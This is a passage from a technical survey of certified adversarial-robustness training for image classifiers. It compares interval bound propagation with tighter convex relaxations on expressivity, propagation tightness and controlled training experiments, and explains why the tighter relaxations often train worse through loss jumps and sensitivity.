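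They present these limits as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because the benchmarks fix ε and don't require robustness right up to the midpoint between two images. If the fixed radius stops short of that midpoint, the 2019 theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, though it may be enormous.

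### Exact bounds and the function max(x, y)

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard than approximation. A relaxation can express a continuous piecewise linear function, the kind that ReLU networks compute, if some finite ReLU network computes the function and the relaxation's bounds for that network equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box.

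With one input, IBP can express every function that only rises or only falls. Nested ReLUs like those in the ramp give a step with exact bounds, and a sum of rising steps is also exact because all the steps reach their highest values at the same end of the interval. IBP fails on functions that both fall and rise, such as |x|. DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope can also express every convex function, including |x|. So can the triangle relaxation, which is the tightest possible relaxation of one ReLU at a time.

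The triangle relaxation also gives exact bounds for many more networks. A convex function with ten kinks can be written as a linear term plus ten ReLUs, each opening to the left or to the right. The triangle is exact for all 1,024 combinations of directions, while DeepPoly with lower slope 0 is exact for essentially one. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that a tighter relaxation therefore makes more good networks available to training within one architecture, but they didn't test this hypothesis by training networks.

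With two inputs, even the triangle fails on a very simple function:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y each range over [0, 1], so does their maximum. IBP bounds y and ReLU(x − y) by [0, 1] each, which gives an upper bound of 2 on their sum. The other single-neuron methods bound the ReLU from above by the chord 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives 0.5(x + y) + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, because the chord is 0.5 at that point while the ReLU is 0.

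No other finite network avoids this. Near some point on the diagonal x = y, each ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader, Müller and colleagues show that the triangle relaxation is no more precise on such a network than on a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y), to which the calculation above applies.

A multi-neuron relaxation can get the exact answer by using more information about the ReLU's inputs. Since x ≤ 1, x − y is at most 1 − y, and since y ≤ 1, 0 is also at most 1 − y. So ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this to the maximum of any number of inputs by taking the maximum of two at a time.

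| Relaxation | All monotone functions of one input | All convex functions of one input | All functions of one input | Bounds on max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | [0, 2] |
| DeepPoly, fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open | [0, 1.5] |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | [0, 1.5] |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | [0, 1] |

Baader, Müller and colleagues do not analyse DeepZ. Its band always contains the triangle relaxation, so it cannot express max(x, y) either, and on the unit square it also gives [0, 1.5]. With one input, its bounds can be looser than IBP's. For ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], IBP gives the exact lower bound of 0, while DeepZ gives −1/2. Applying a second ReLU leaves the function unchanged but raises DeepZ's bound to −1/3, and k ReLUs in a row give −1/(k + 1), which approaches 0 but never reaches it.

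Certification depends only on the sign of a margin, so a small error is often harmless. Even IBP can approximate the true range of max(x, y) as closely as desired on every box, by the universal approximation theorem. The practical advantage of a tighter relaxation would be a smaller network for the same precision, but these expressivity results don't measure network size.

### How far multi-neuron relaxations reach

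Some error remains even when a relaxation considers more neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev study the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of the whole layer's joint graph. In their example, an affine layer and a ReLU layer turn a square of inputs into a small triangle with two arms that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum on this shape is 1. Any convex enclosure also contains the midpoint of the arms' ends, (1, 1), where the value is 0.

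Scaling the weights makes the error as large as desired. Relaxations that span several layers have the same limitation unless they cover the whole network, because extra layers that copy their inputs can separate the two parts of the example. Mao, Zhang and Vechev extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks, and conclude that exact verification requires more than a convex relaxation, such as branch-and-bound.

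They also prove that for any piecewise linear function and any one convex input region, some network computes the function on that region and has exact layer-by-layer multi-neuron bounds there. They contrast this with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on max(x, y), but the comparison is uneven because that negative result requires exact bounds on every box, not just on one chosen region. Their construction also adds layers that clip the output to its true range on the chosen region, so the designer has to know that range already. Clipping works for intervals too. If a network clips y + ReLU(x − y) to [0, 1], IBP bounds it exactly on the unit square. The multi-neuron treatment of max(x, y) is better evidence of an advantage because it gives exact bounds on every box.

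Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may be more effective, but leave practical algorithms to future work. They used a tool called *PaperFormalizer* (2026) to help check all their proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

### Propagation tightness

Existence theorems don't describe the networks that IBP training actually produces. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study these networks through a quantity they call propagation tightness:

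τ = (width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs) / (width of the IBP box).

A τ of 1 means IBP loses no precision, and a τ near 0 means its boxes are far too wide. In a network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change τ, so τ measures precision separately from the size of the outputs.

The theory concerns deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without ReLUs. With L layers, the two radii are

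optimal: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε and IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε.

The optimal box is calculated by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. τ is 1/2 for the earlier example that adds a + b to a − b.

IBP is exact in a two-layer network only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If no weight is zero, the sign of input j's effect on output i is then the product of one sign that depends only on i and another that depends only on j. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. The outputs fall into two groups, and increasing any input raises one group and lowers the other. This is very restrictive for a ten-class classifier, which is why Mao, Müller and colleagues describe exactness under IBP as an extreme form of regularisation.

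An untrained network is far from meeting this condition. A sum of d random terms of mixed sign grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. For random Gaussian weights and a hidden layer of width d, τ is therefore about 1.25/√d, or 0.056 for d = 500. τ falls exponentially with depth. With six layers and hidden widths of at least 500, it is at most 0.00018, so the IBP box is over 5,000 times too wide.

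Mao, Müller and colleagues also prove that IBP training increases τ, but only under strong assumptions. The network must be linear and have the same τ for every pair of input and output, and changes in the weights must affect the optimal radii proportionally less than the IBP radii. Then a small gradient step that reduces the part of the loss due to the perturbation cannot reduce τ. Lean has checked this proof too, but that doesn't show that real training meets the assumptions.

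### How IBP training changes tightness and accuracy

For ReLU networks, they measured τ on boxes so small that no ReLU changes state. On a small MNIST network, this approximated the true value well, with an average error of at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and 2.2% at ε = 0.1. They then compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using a four-layer convolutional network, taking the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers.

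| Method | ε | Tightness τ | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
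| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

IBP training changes the network until IBP's normally loose bounds become nearly tight. At 8/255, the IBP boxes are about 2% wider than the best possible boxes on the IBP-trained network, but more than 100 times as wide on the PGD-trained network. This explains why Gowal and colleagues found that, after IBP training, intervals certified nearly as many images as a much slower verifier.

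Standard accuracy falls as τ rises at both radii, but the trend in certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, COLT and IBP-R certify about 10 points more than IBP, even though IBP boxes on their networks are at least 30 times as wide as they need to be. A strong verifier can evidently prove robustness even when a network's weights don't give tight interval bounds. At 8/255 the order reverses, and the two methods with τ near 1 certify the most.

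Mao, Müller and colleagues also varied the size of the box that SABR propagates during training, on a CNN7 at 2/255. Shrinking the box from the full perturbation set reduced τ and improved both standard and certified accuracy until the box was 0.4 times the full radius, where τ fell below 0.5. Full IBP training at 2/255 therefore forces more tightness than certification requires. For a given network, τ depended mainly on the size of the propagated box and much less on ε.

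Depth and width also affect certified accuracy. With IBP training at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network could in principle fit more. Widening a CNN7 helped, with diminishing returns. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy on the test images from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R. At 8/255, the same change lowered IBP's result from 34.17% to 33.98%. This pattern fits the theory, in which untrained networks lose tightness exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

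Zonotopes would avoid much of this pressure on the weights. They represent affine layers exactly, so their bounds on a deep linear network are optimal for any weights, without sign restrictions. In a ReLU network, the only looseness that training could remove comes from unstable ReLUs. If Mao, Müller and colleagues are right, training directly on zonotope bounds should reduce standard accuracy less than IBP training does, provided that gradient descent can find good weights. COLT has higher standard accuracy than IBP at 2/255, which is consistent with this prediction but is weak evidence for it, because IBP-R has the same lead without zonotopes.

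## Experiments that change only the relaxation

If training always found the best weights, a strictly tighter relaxation could never certify fewer images. One way to study how close gradient descent comes to those weights is to fix the network and the data, change the bound in the training loss, and compare the results.

### Early comparisons

Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with the successor to Wong and Kolter's method, which uses the same bounds as DeepZ but computes them faster with random projections. They certified both sets of networks with an exact solver, so neither method had the advantage of being tested with its own bounds. The table lists certified accuracy in percent, converted from their error rates.

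| Setting | Wong and co-workers | IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 73.1 | 92.0 |
| SVHN, ε = 0.01 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20.8 | 32.0 |

IBP's lead is small at small radii and grows with the radius. But the two columns differ in network size and training schedule as well as in the bound. The IBP networks were larger because the other method could not scale to that size. Gowal and colleagues report that IBP also leads at equal size, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it needed the larger network to match the other method.

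*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, reports a clear exception at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, keeping CROWN-IBP's tighter bound in the loss throughout training gave 54.0% certified accuracy, compared with 44.8% for IBP on the same architecture. A better certifier could not have closed this gap, because PGD alone reduced the IBP network's accuracy to 50.3%, and no verifier could certify more than that. Even the better IBP network of Gowal and colleagues, certified with an exact solver, was 4 points behind. At larger radii, Zhang and colleagues gradually replaced the tighter bound with IBP during training, because they believed the tighter bound would restrict the network too much.

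### Five relaxations on the same networks

Jovanović and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with five relaxations on four datasets. Their dense network has five layers, and their convolutional network has one convolutional layer followed by two dense ones. CIFAR-10 needed a second convolutional layer to give useful accuracy. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They certified each network with the relaxation that had trained it. These are the certified accuracies in percent, with the relaxations in order of tightness on an ordinary network:

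| Relaxation | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | FashionMNIST, dense | FashionMNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| DeepPoly | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

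IBP beats DeepZ in all six columns, by 4.4 to 18 points. Only CROWN-IBP (R) beats IBP anywhere, on the dense FashionMNIST network, and its 0.7-point lead is probably noise. Over ten random seeds, IBP averaged 41.5% on that network, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

Variation between seeds also weakens one of IBP's wins. Its 74.0% on the dense MNIST network is the best of ten runs, which averaged 70.7%, almost the same as the single CROWN-IBP (R) run. Jovanović and colleagues repeated only the IBP runs, because repeating the others would have taken too much computation. The gaps on the convolutional MNIST and FashionMNIST networks are far too large to come from IBP's seed variation, which has a standard deviation below one point there.

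Among the four tighter relaxations, tightness predicts little about performance. hBox beats DeepZ in three columns and loses in the other three. DeepPoly is tighter than DeepZ but does worse in four of the five columns where both ran. The results are much stronger evidence that IBP usually wins than that performance improves as relaxations get looser.

### Smaller radii

At the smaller radii in the original paper's appendix, DeepZ sometimes has higher certified accuracy than IBP. *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (Jovanović, 2022), a summary by the lead author, therefore overstates the result when it says that tighter relaxations consistently do worse than IBP across a wide range of settings. Each cell gives certified accuracy in percent for IBP, then DeepZ.

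| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 89.5 / 92.5 | 82.4 / 85.1 | 74.0 / 64.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 94.6 / 94.9 | 91.3 / 88.8 | 86.8 / 69.8 |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 67.9 / 70.2 | 57.9 / 51.6 | 40.4 / 35.0 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 72.7 / 64.8 | 61.4 / 53.4 | 52.0 / 34.0 |

DeepZ leads in four of the twelve cells, three of them at the smallest radius. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at radii that small, and they chose larger ones for their main results because the differences are clearest there. They tuned the training settings separately for each relaxation on MNIST, then reused them on FashionMNIST without further tuning, so the FashionMNIST rows are less reliable than the MNIST rows.

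### Does a weak certifier explain the gap?

Training adapts a network to the relaxation in its loss, so the ranking of networks can depend on which relaxation is used to certify them. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by certifying each MNIST network with all five relaxations. The results below are for the convolutional network at ε = 0.3. The column headings for DeepZ and DeepPoly appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix, so the results here use the order that agrees with the main results.

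| Trained with | Certified with IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 12.4 | 46.7 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| DeepZ | 0.4 | 25.8 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| DeepPoly | 0.0 | 0.3 | 55.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

On the IBP-trained network, intervals certify 86.8% of the images and DeepZ only 12.4%, the reverse of their order of tightness on an ordinary network. This confirms the concern about Koller and colleagues' set-based experiments, which verified IBP-trained networks with zonotopes. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect on another IBP-trained MNIST network at a perturbation radius of 0.3, where IBP failed to certify 10.7% of the images and Wong and Kolter's bounds failed on 97.8%.

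The DeepZ network gains 4.2 points when DeepPoly certifies it, and a complete verifier might add more. Accuracy under PGD is the ceiling for any verifier:

| Setting | DeepZ network under PGD (%) | IBP network, certified by intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 40.7 | 52.0 |
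| SVHN | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.6 | 29.0 |

A perfect verifier could put the DeepZ network ahead on MNIST, but not in the last four rows. On MNIST, a stronger verifier might also certify a few more images for the IBP networks.

On SVHN, the choice of certifier may well decide whether CROWN-IBP (R) or IBP ranks higher. The CROWN-IBP (R) network has 65.8% standard and 37.2% adversarial accuracy, compared with 41.6% and 30.9% for IBP, but its certified accuracy is 1.4 points lower. The weight on the ordinary loss also differed, staying at one half for CROWN-IBP (R) and falling to zero for IBP, so the comparison reflects different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness as well as different relaxations.

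To avoid differences between certifiers, Balauca and colleagues used the same branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BAB, for every network. They trained CNN3, a small network with two convolutional layers, by ordinary gradient descent. Each table cell gives standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Training relaxation | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
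| IBP | 96.02 / 91.23 | 91.02 / 77.23 | 48.05 / 37.69 | 34.63 / 25.72 |
| hBox | 94.79 / 88.18 | 83.75 / 57.86 | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 94.33 / 88.76 | 86.97 / 70.55 | 44.49 / 35.75 | 31.60 / 22.66 |
| DeepPoly | 95.95 / 90.04 | 85.70 / 66.69 | 47.70 / 36.72 | 33.06 / 22.97 |

IBP still has the highest certified and adversarial accuracy in every setting. For every network in the table, certified accuracy is within 0.1 points of adversarial accuracy, so a better verifier could barely raise it. The networks trained with tighter relaxations therefore have lower certified accuracy because they are less robust, not because the verifier is imprecise.

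As before, the gap grows with the radius. On MNIST, IBP leads DeepPoly by 1.2 points at radius 0.1 and by 10.5 at 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 the lead grows from 1.0 to 2.8 points. Nobody has tested DeepZ under these conditions, but it seems likely to give a similar result, since DeepPoly is close to it in tightness and did about as badly in the earlier comparison.

### Network size

CNN3 has only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters, and the result changes with size. Balauca and colleagues also trained a smaller version, CNN3-tiny, and a larger network with five layers, CNN5. These are the certified accuracies with ordinary gradients and the same verifier:

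| Network and setting | Parameters | IBP (%) | DeepPoly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny, MNIST, 0.1 | 1,100 | 82.46 | 68.47 |
| CNN3, MNIST, 0.1 | 5,200 | 91.23 | 90.04 |
| CNN5, MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 95.82 | 95.95 |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6,800 | 37.69 | 36.72 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 45.36 | 53.16 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, DeepPoly goes from trailing IBP by one point to leading it by nearly 8 points in certified accuracy when the network is larger. Its standard accuracy is also higher, at 65.43% against 54.92%. The verifier does not explain the gap, because the IBP network's adversarial accuracy is 45.36%, the same as its certified accuracy. This result and the CROWN-IBP result of Zhang and colleagues are good evidence that the paradox does not hold at small radii once the network is large enough. Balauca and colleagues expected tightness to matter more in deeper networks,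 where errors from loose bounds can grow exponentially.

Their experiments don't settle what happens at large radii, because they report no plain DeepPoly training of CNN5 on MNIST at radius 0.3 or on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. But the earlier comparison by Gowal and colleagues included networks of up to 1.2 million parameters, and IBP still performed best at those radii.

A fixed architecture also hides the difference in training time. IBP training of CNN5 on CIFAR-10 took one hour on one graphics card. Plain DeepPoly training would take around 180 hours on the same kind of card, estimated from the figure that Balauca and colleagues report for a smoothed version that needs roughly twice the computation. A practitioner could instead use that time to train a larger network with IBP. Mao and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN7 reached 55.99% at the same radius, higher than the DeepPoly-trained CNN5,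 though it has 60 times as many parameters.

### Over-regularisation by tighter relaxations

Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on linear relaxations over-regularises the network, especially at large radii. They trained a small four-layer MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, and tracked the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank as the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the verified error rose little. The low standard accuracy of Wong-trained networks at large radii is consistent with this explanation. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison on MNIST at ε = 0.3, standard accuracy was 86.5% with Wong's method and 98.3% with IBP.

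How tight a bound is on an ordinary network is a poor guide to how tight it is after training. On the convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3, the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is 17.2 points when DeepZ is used for both training and certification, and 2.9 points when IBP is used for both. At 0.1 the gaps are 0.8 and 0.4 points. IBP training evidently removes nearly all the looseness of its bounds at both radii, whereas DeepZ training leaves much of the looseness in its own bounds at 0.3. The remaining looseness keeps the loss high, and shrinking the weights is one way to reduce it. This would explain why a tighter bound can restrict a network more, and why the paradox is stronger at large radii.

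There is still little evidence for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues present it as a conjecture, and smaller weights could be a result of poor training instead of its cause. The explanation also fails for hBox, whose bounds are never looser than those of IBP on the same weights, but which trained much worse networks, by 17 points on the dense MNIST network and by 19 points on CNN3 at 0.3. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the hBox loss, which mislead gradient descent.

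### Training settings designed for intervals

Researchers have spent years improving IBP training, and settings that suit intervals may hurt the tighter relaxations. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, Balauca and colleagues started every relaxation from an initialisation designed for IBP and followed schedules from the IBP literature. This might explain part of IBP's lead on CNN3, and it makes DeepPoly's win on CNN5 more impressive.

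Jovanović and colleagues tested such explanations on MNIST at 0.3. They tried four other initialisations, a different weight penalty, doubled and halved learning rates, plain stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser, and training on 10, 30 or 50% of the data. On the convolutional network, IBP led DeepZ by 16 to 19 points in all eleven variations. Initialisation made little difference there, with DeepZ reaching between 67.1% and 69.7% under the four alternatives, compared with 69.8% originally.

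The results for the dense network are less stable. IBP stayed ahead of DeepZ in every variation, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 1.6 with one common initialisation and to 0.2 with the doubled learning rate. At that learning rate, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 70.3% and IBP 61.1%. Jovanović and colleagues describe the order of the relaxations as fairly consistent, which is accurate for the convolutional network but overstated for the dense one. The checks changed one setting at a time from a tuned starting point, so an untried combination of settings might still suit DeepZ better.

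On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the training recipes differed along with the relaxations:

- On SVHN, IBP trained for 2,200 epochs and DeepZ for 100. Jovanović and colleagues report that longer training did not help DeepZ.
- On CIFAR-10, IBP trained for 3,200 epochs in batches of 512 and DeepZ for 240 epochs in batches of 50. Because of the smaller batches, this comes to roughly 310,000 weight updates for IBP and 240,000 for DeepZ, a much smaller difference than the epochs suggest.
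- DeepZ and hBox on CIFAR-10 also used 50 random projections to estimate their bounds during training, which adds noise that IBP does not have.

The MNIST results are therefore this study's best evidence about the relaxations themselves, even though MNIST is the easiest of the four datasets.

### Changing tightness alone

Replacing IBP with DeepZ changes the tightness of the bounds, but also how the loss responds to the weights, which weights make the bounds tight, and how much memory and time each step needs. A controlled comparison can therefore show that the replacement lowers certified accuracy on a given network with a given recipe, but not that tightness is the reason or that a different optimiser would fail in the same way.

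Jovanović and colleagues came closer to isolating tightness by making IBP deliberately looser. Before every ReLU, they widened the interval [l, u] to [l − ω, u + ω], which keeps the bounds continuous in the weights. They trained the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with four random seeds for each value of ω:

| Added looseness ω | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4 ± 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 82.0 ± 0.6 |
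| 1 | 80.0 ± 0.6 |
| 2 | 73.4 ± 2.0 |
| 3 | 45.4 ± 12.2 |
| 5 | 13.4 ± 0.9 |

Certified accuracy falls steadily as the bounds loosen, so looser bounds are not better in themselves. Part of the fall occurs because certification used the same widened intervals. Tighter bounds also did better in the set-based experiments of Koller and colleagues, by about one point on MNIST, though those experiments used a different kind of loss.

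## Measurements of the training loss: jumps and sensitivity

Loosening the intervals made training worse, so looseness cannot be the reason intervals train well. The leading explanation is that tighter bounds give a loss that is hard to minimise by gradient descent. Balunovic and Vechev already suspected this when they designed COLT. Jovanović and colleagues made the idea more precise by deriving, for each relaxation, whether a bound can jump when a weight changes slightly and how complicated the formula relating the bound to the weights is. Balauca and colleagues accept this explanation, and De Palma says IBP is the usual choice for training because of its favourable optimisation properties.

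### One weight and three bounds

Adding a trainable weight w to the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows the first property. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) for x in [−1, 1], and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, so perfect bounds would have half-width 0 for every w. For w between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are unstable, with l = w − 1 and u = w + 1.

- IBP gives each ReLU the interval [0, 1 + w], so the difference lies within ±(1 + w). Once w passes 1, each interval is [w − 1, w + 1] and the half-width stays at 2.
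- DeepZ uses the slope λ = u/(u − l) = (1 + w)/2 and the offset μ = −λl/2 = (1 − w²)/4. The shared part of the two affine forms cancels, which leaves μe₂ − μe₃, with half-width 2μ = (1 − w²)/2.
- hBox treats unstable ReLUs as IBP does, so its half-width is also 1 + w. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, hBox keeps their exact affine forms, and the half-width drops to 0.

| w | IBP | hBox | DeepZ |
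|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The IBP half-width increases linearly with w and then levels off at 2. The hBox half-width follows the same line until w = 1, where it drops abruptly. The DeepZ half-width rises smoothly to a low peak at w = 0 and then falls smoothly.

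Suppose gradient descent minimizes the half-width. With hBox, the slope is 1 everywhere between w = −1 and w = 1, so descent from w = 0.99 moves left, away from the perfect bound at w = 1, until it reaches w = −1, where both ReLUs are off. IBP leads to the same point. With DeepZ, the derivative is −w, so descent moves to the nearer of w = −1 and w = 1, and gets stuck only if it starts at exactly w = 0.

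The example explains what is wrong with hBox, but not why IBP beats DeepZ. Of the three, DeepZ guides training best here. Its one weakness is that the outcome depends on the starting value of w. If the rest of the network needs both ReLUs on, DeepZ moves w in the wrong direction from a start at w = −0.1, but IBP does so from every start between −1 and 1.

### The jump in DeepPoly

DeepPoly jumps at a different place. Consider the single output ReLU(x + w) + 1, again with x in [−1, 1]. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1, and IBP computes it exactly. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from below by 0 if −l ≥ u, which here means w ≤ 0, and by x + w otherwise. Its lower bound on the output is therefore 1 for w between −1 and 0, but drops to 0 as w passes 0 and then equals w until w reaches 1. The DeepZ lower bound, (1 + w²)/2, dips smoothly to 0.5 at w = 0.

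Training usually tries to raise a lower bound like this one. At w = 0.1, the gradient points towards w = 1, although a small step the other way would make the bound exact. If another part of the loss pushes w up through 0, the bound drops abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect this beforehand. Balauca and colleagues use the same function as a toy loss to be minimised. Descent from a positive w then lowers the loss towards 0, crosses the jump, and ends on the flat stretch where the loss is 1. The gradient there is zero, so descent cannot return.

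### Why IBP and DeepZ cannot jump

IBP bounds are continuous in the weights. Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's bounds and the weights using addition, multiplication, absolute values and max(0, ·), which are all continuous, and a composition of continuous functions is continuous.

DeepZ needs more care because it changes rules when a ReLU becomes stable. While every ReLU keeps its status, the bounds are again a chain of continuous operations, and the division by u − l is safe because u − l is positive for an unstable neuron. That leaves the points where the status changes:

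- As l rises to 0, the band closes onto y = x, as described earlier, and this is the rule for an active ReLU.
- As u falls to 0, λ and μ both go to 0. The band closes onto y = 0, the rule for an inactive ReLU.
- If l and u reach 0 together, λ may have no limit. But the neuron's centre and all its generator coefficients then shrink to 0, and λ never exceeds 1, so the output shrinks to 0 as well.

A relaxation avoids jumps if its rules give the same result wherever they meet. hBox's rules give different results at l = 0. CROWN-IBP (R) has the same jump as DeepPoly because it uses DeepPoly's lower bounds in its final pass.

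### Sensitivity as a polynomial degree

The DeepZ loss has no jumps, so Jovanović and colleagues propose sensitivity as another explanation for DeepZ's poor results. To measure it, they shift all the first-layer weights by δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as functions of δ. Each function is a ratio of two polynomials, and the sensitivity is N if neither polynomial has a degree above N.

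With IBP, the bounds after the first layer are linear in δ. Affine layers add and scale linear functions, and a ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with 0. The degree in δ therefore never rises above 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The same holds for hBox.

DeepZ raises the degree at every layer. Suppose each layer has M neurons.

1. After the first affine layer, l and u have degree 1. The slope λ = u/(u − l) is a ratio of two linear functions, and multiplying it by the neuron's own linear form gives degree 2.
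2. The next affine layer adds M fractions with different denominators. Putting them over a common denominator multiplies the degree by M, which gives 2M.
3. At a later ReLU, l and u are themselves ratios of degree N. Then λ has degree up to 2N, and its product with the neuron's form has degree up to 3N. The affine layer that follows multiplies this by M again.

Each later pair of ReLU and affine layers therefore multiplies the degree by 3M. With B such pairs, the result is

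2M · (3M)^B = 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

DeepPoly has the same value because its upper bound is the same chord. CROWN-IBP (R) takes l and u from IBP, so λ always has degree 1 and the total is about 2M^(B+1). For the dense MNIST network in these experiments, with B = 3 and at most M = 400 neurons per layer, the formulas give 1.4 trillion for DeepZ, 51 billion for CROWN-IBP (R) and 1 for IBP.

A case small enough to work by hand shows how to read such numbers. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let two hidden neurons compute

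v₁ = (1 + δ)x + 0.5 and v₂ = (2 + δ)x + 0.5.

The output is ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂). A neuron ax + c with a > |c| has l = c − a and u = c + a, so the lower edge of its DeepZ band reaches λl = (c² − a²)/(2a). Adding the two gives the lower bound

−(3 + 2δ)(4δ² + 12δ + 7) / (8(1 + δ)(2 + δ)).

At δ = 0 this is −1.3125. The numerator has degree 3 and the denominator has degree 2. With M = 2 and B = 0, the formula allows degrees up to 4. The IBP upper bound for the same output is 4 + 2δ, which has degree 1, and the IBP lower bound is 0.

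So the DeepZ value is an upper limit on the degree, as Jovanović and colleagues say, whereas the IBP value is exact. The example also shows that a function of high degree can have little curvature. Between δ = 0 and δ = 1, the slope of this cubic ratio changes only from −1.16 to −1.05, so optimizing it by gradient descent would be almost as easy as optimizing a straight line. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients matter too, but these depend on the weights and have no convenient worst-case formula. A degree of 1 doesn't guarantee an easy loss either, because the IBP bound is only piecewise linear, and a function made of many linear pieces can have many local minima.

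### The losses of real networks

To show that jumps and sensitivity can both harm training, Jovanović and colleagues used tiny networks with random integer weights and two hidden layers of ten neurons. They used gradient descent to try to raise the lower bound of one output. In one network, DeepPoly allowed a higher value than IBP, but descent with DeepPoly crossed a jump and ended at a lower value. In another, DeepZ was tighter than IBP at every point plotted, but descent with DeepZ stopped at a poor local maximum, while descent with IBP reached a higher value. They chose these networks from a larger sample as the best illustrations of the problem, so the examples show that such failures occur but not how often.

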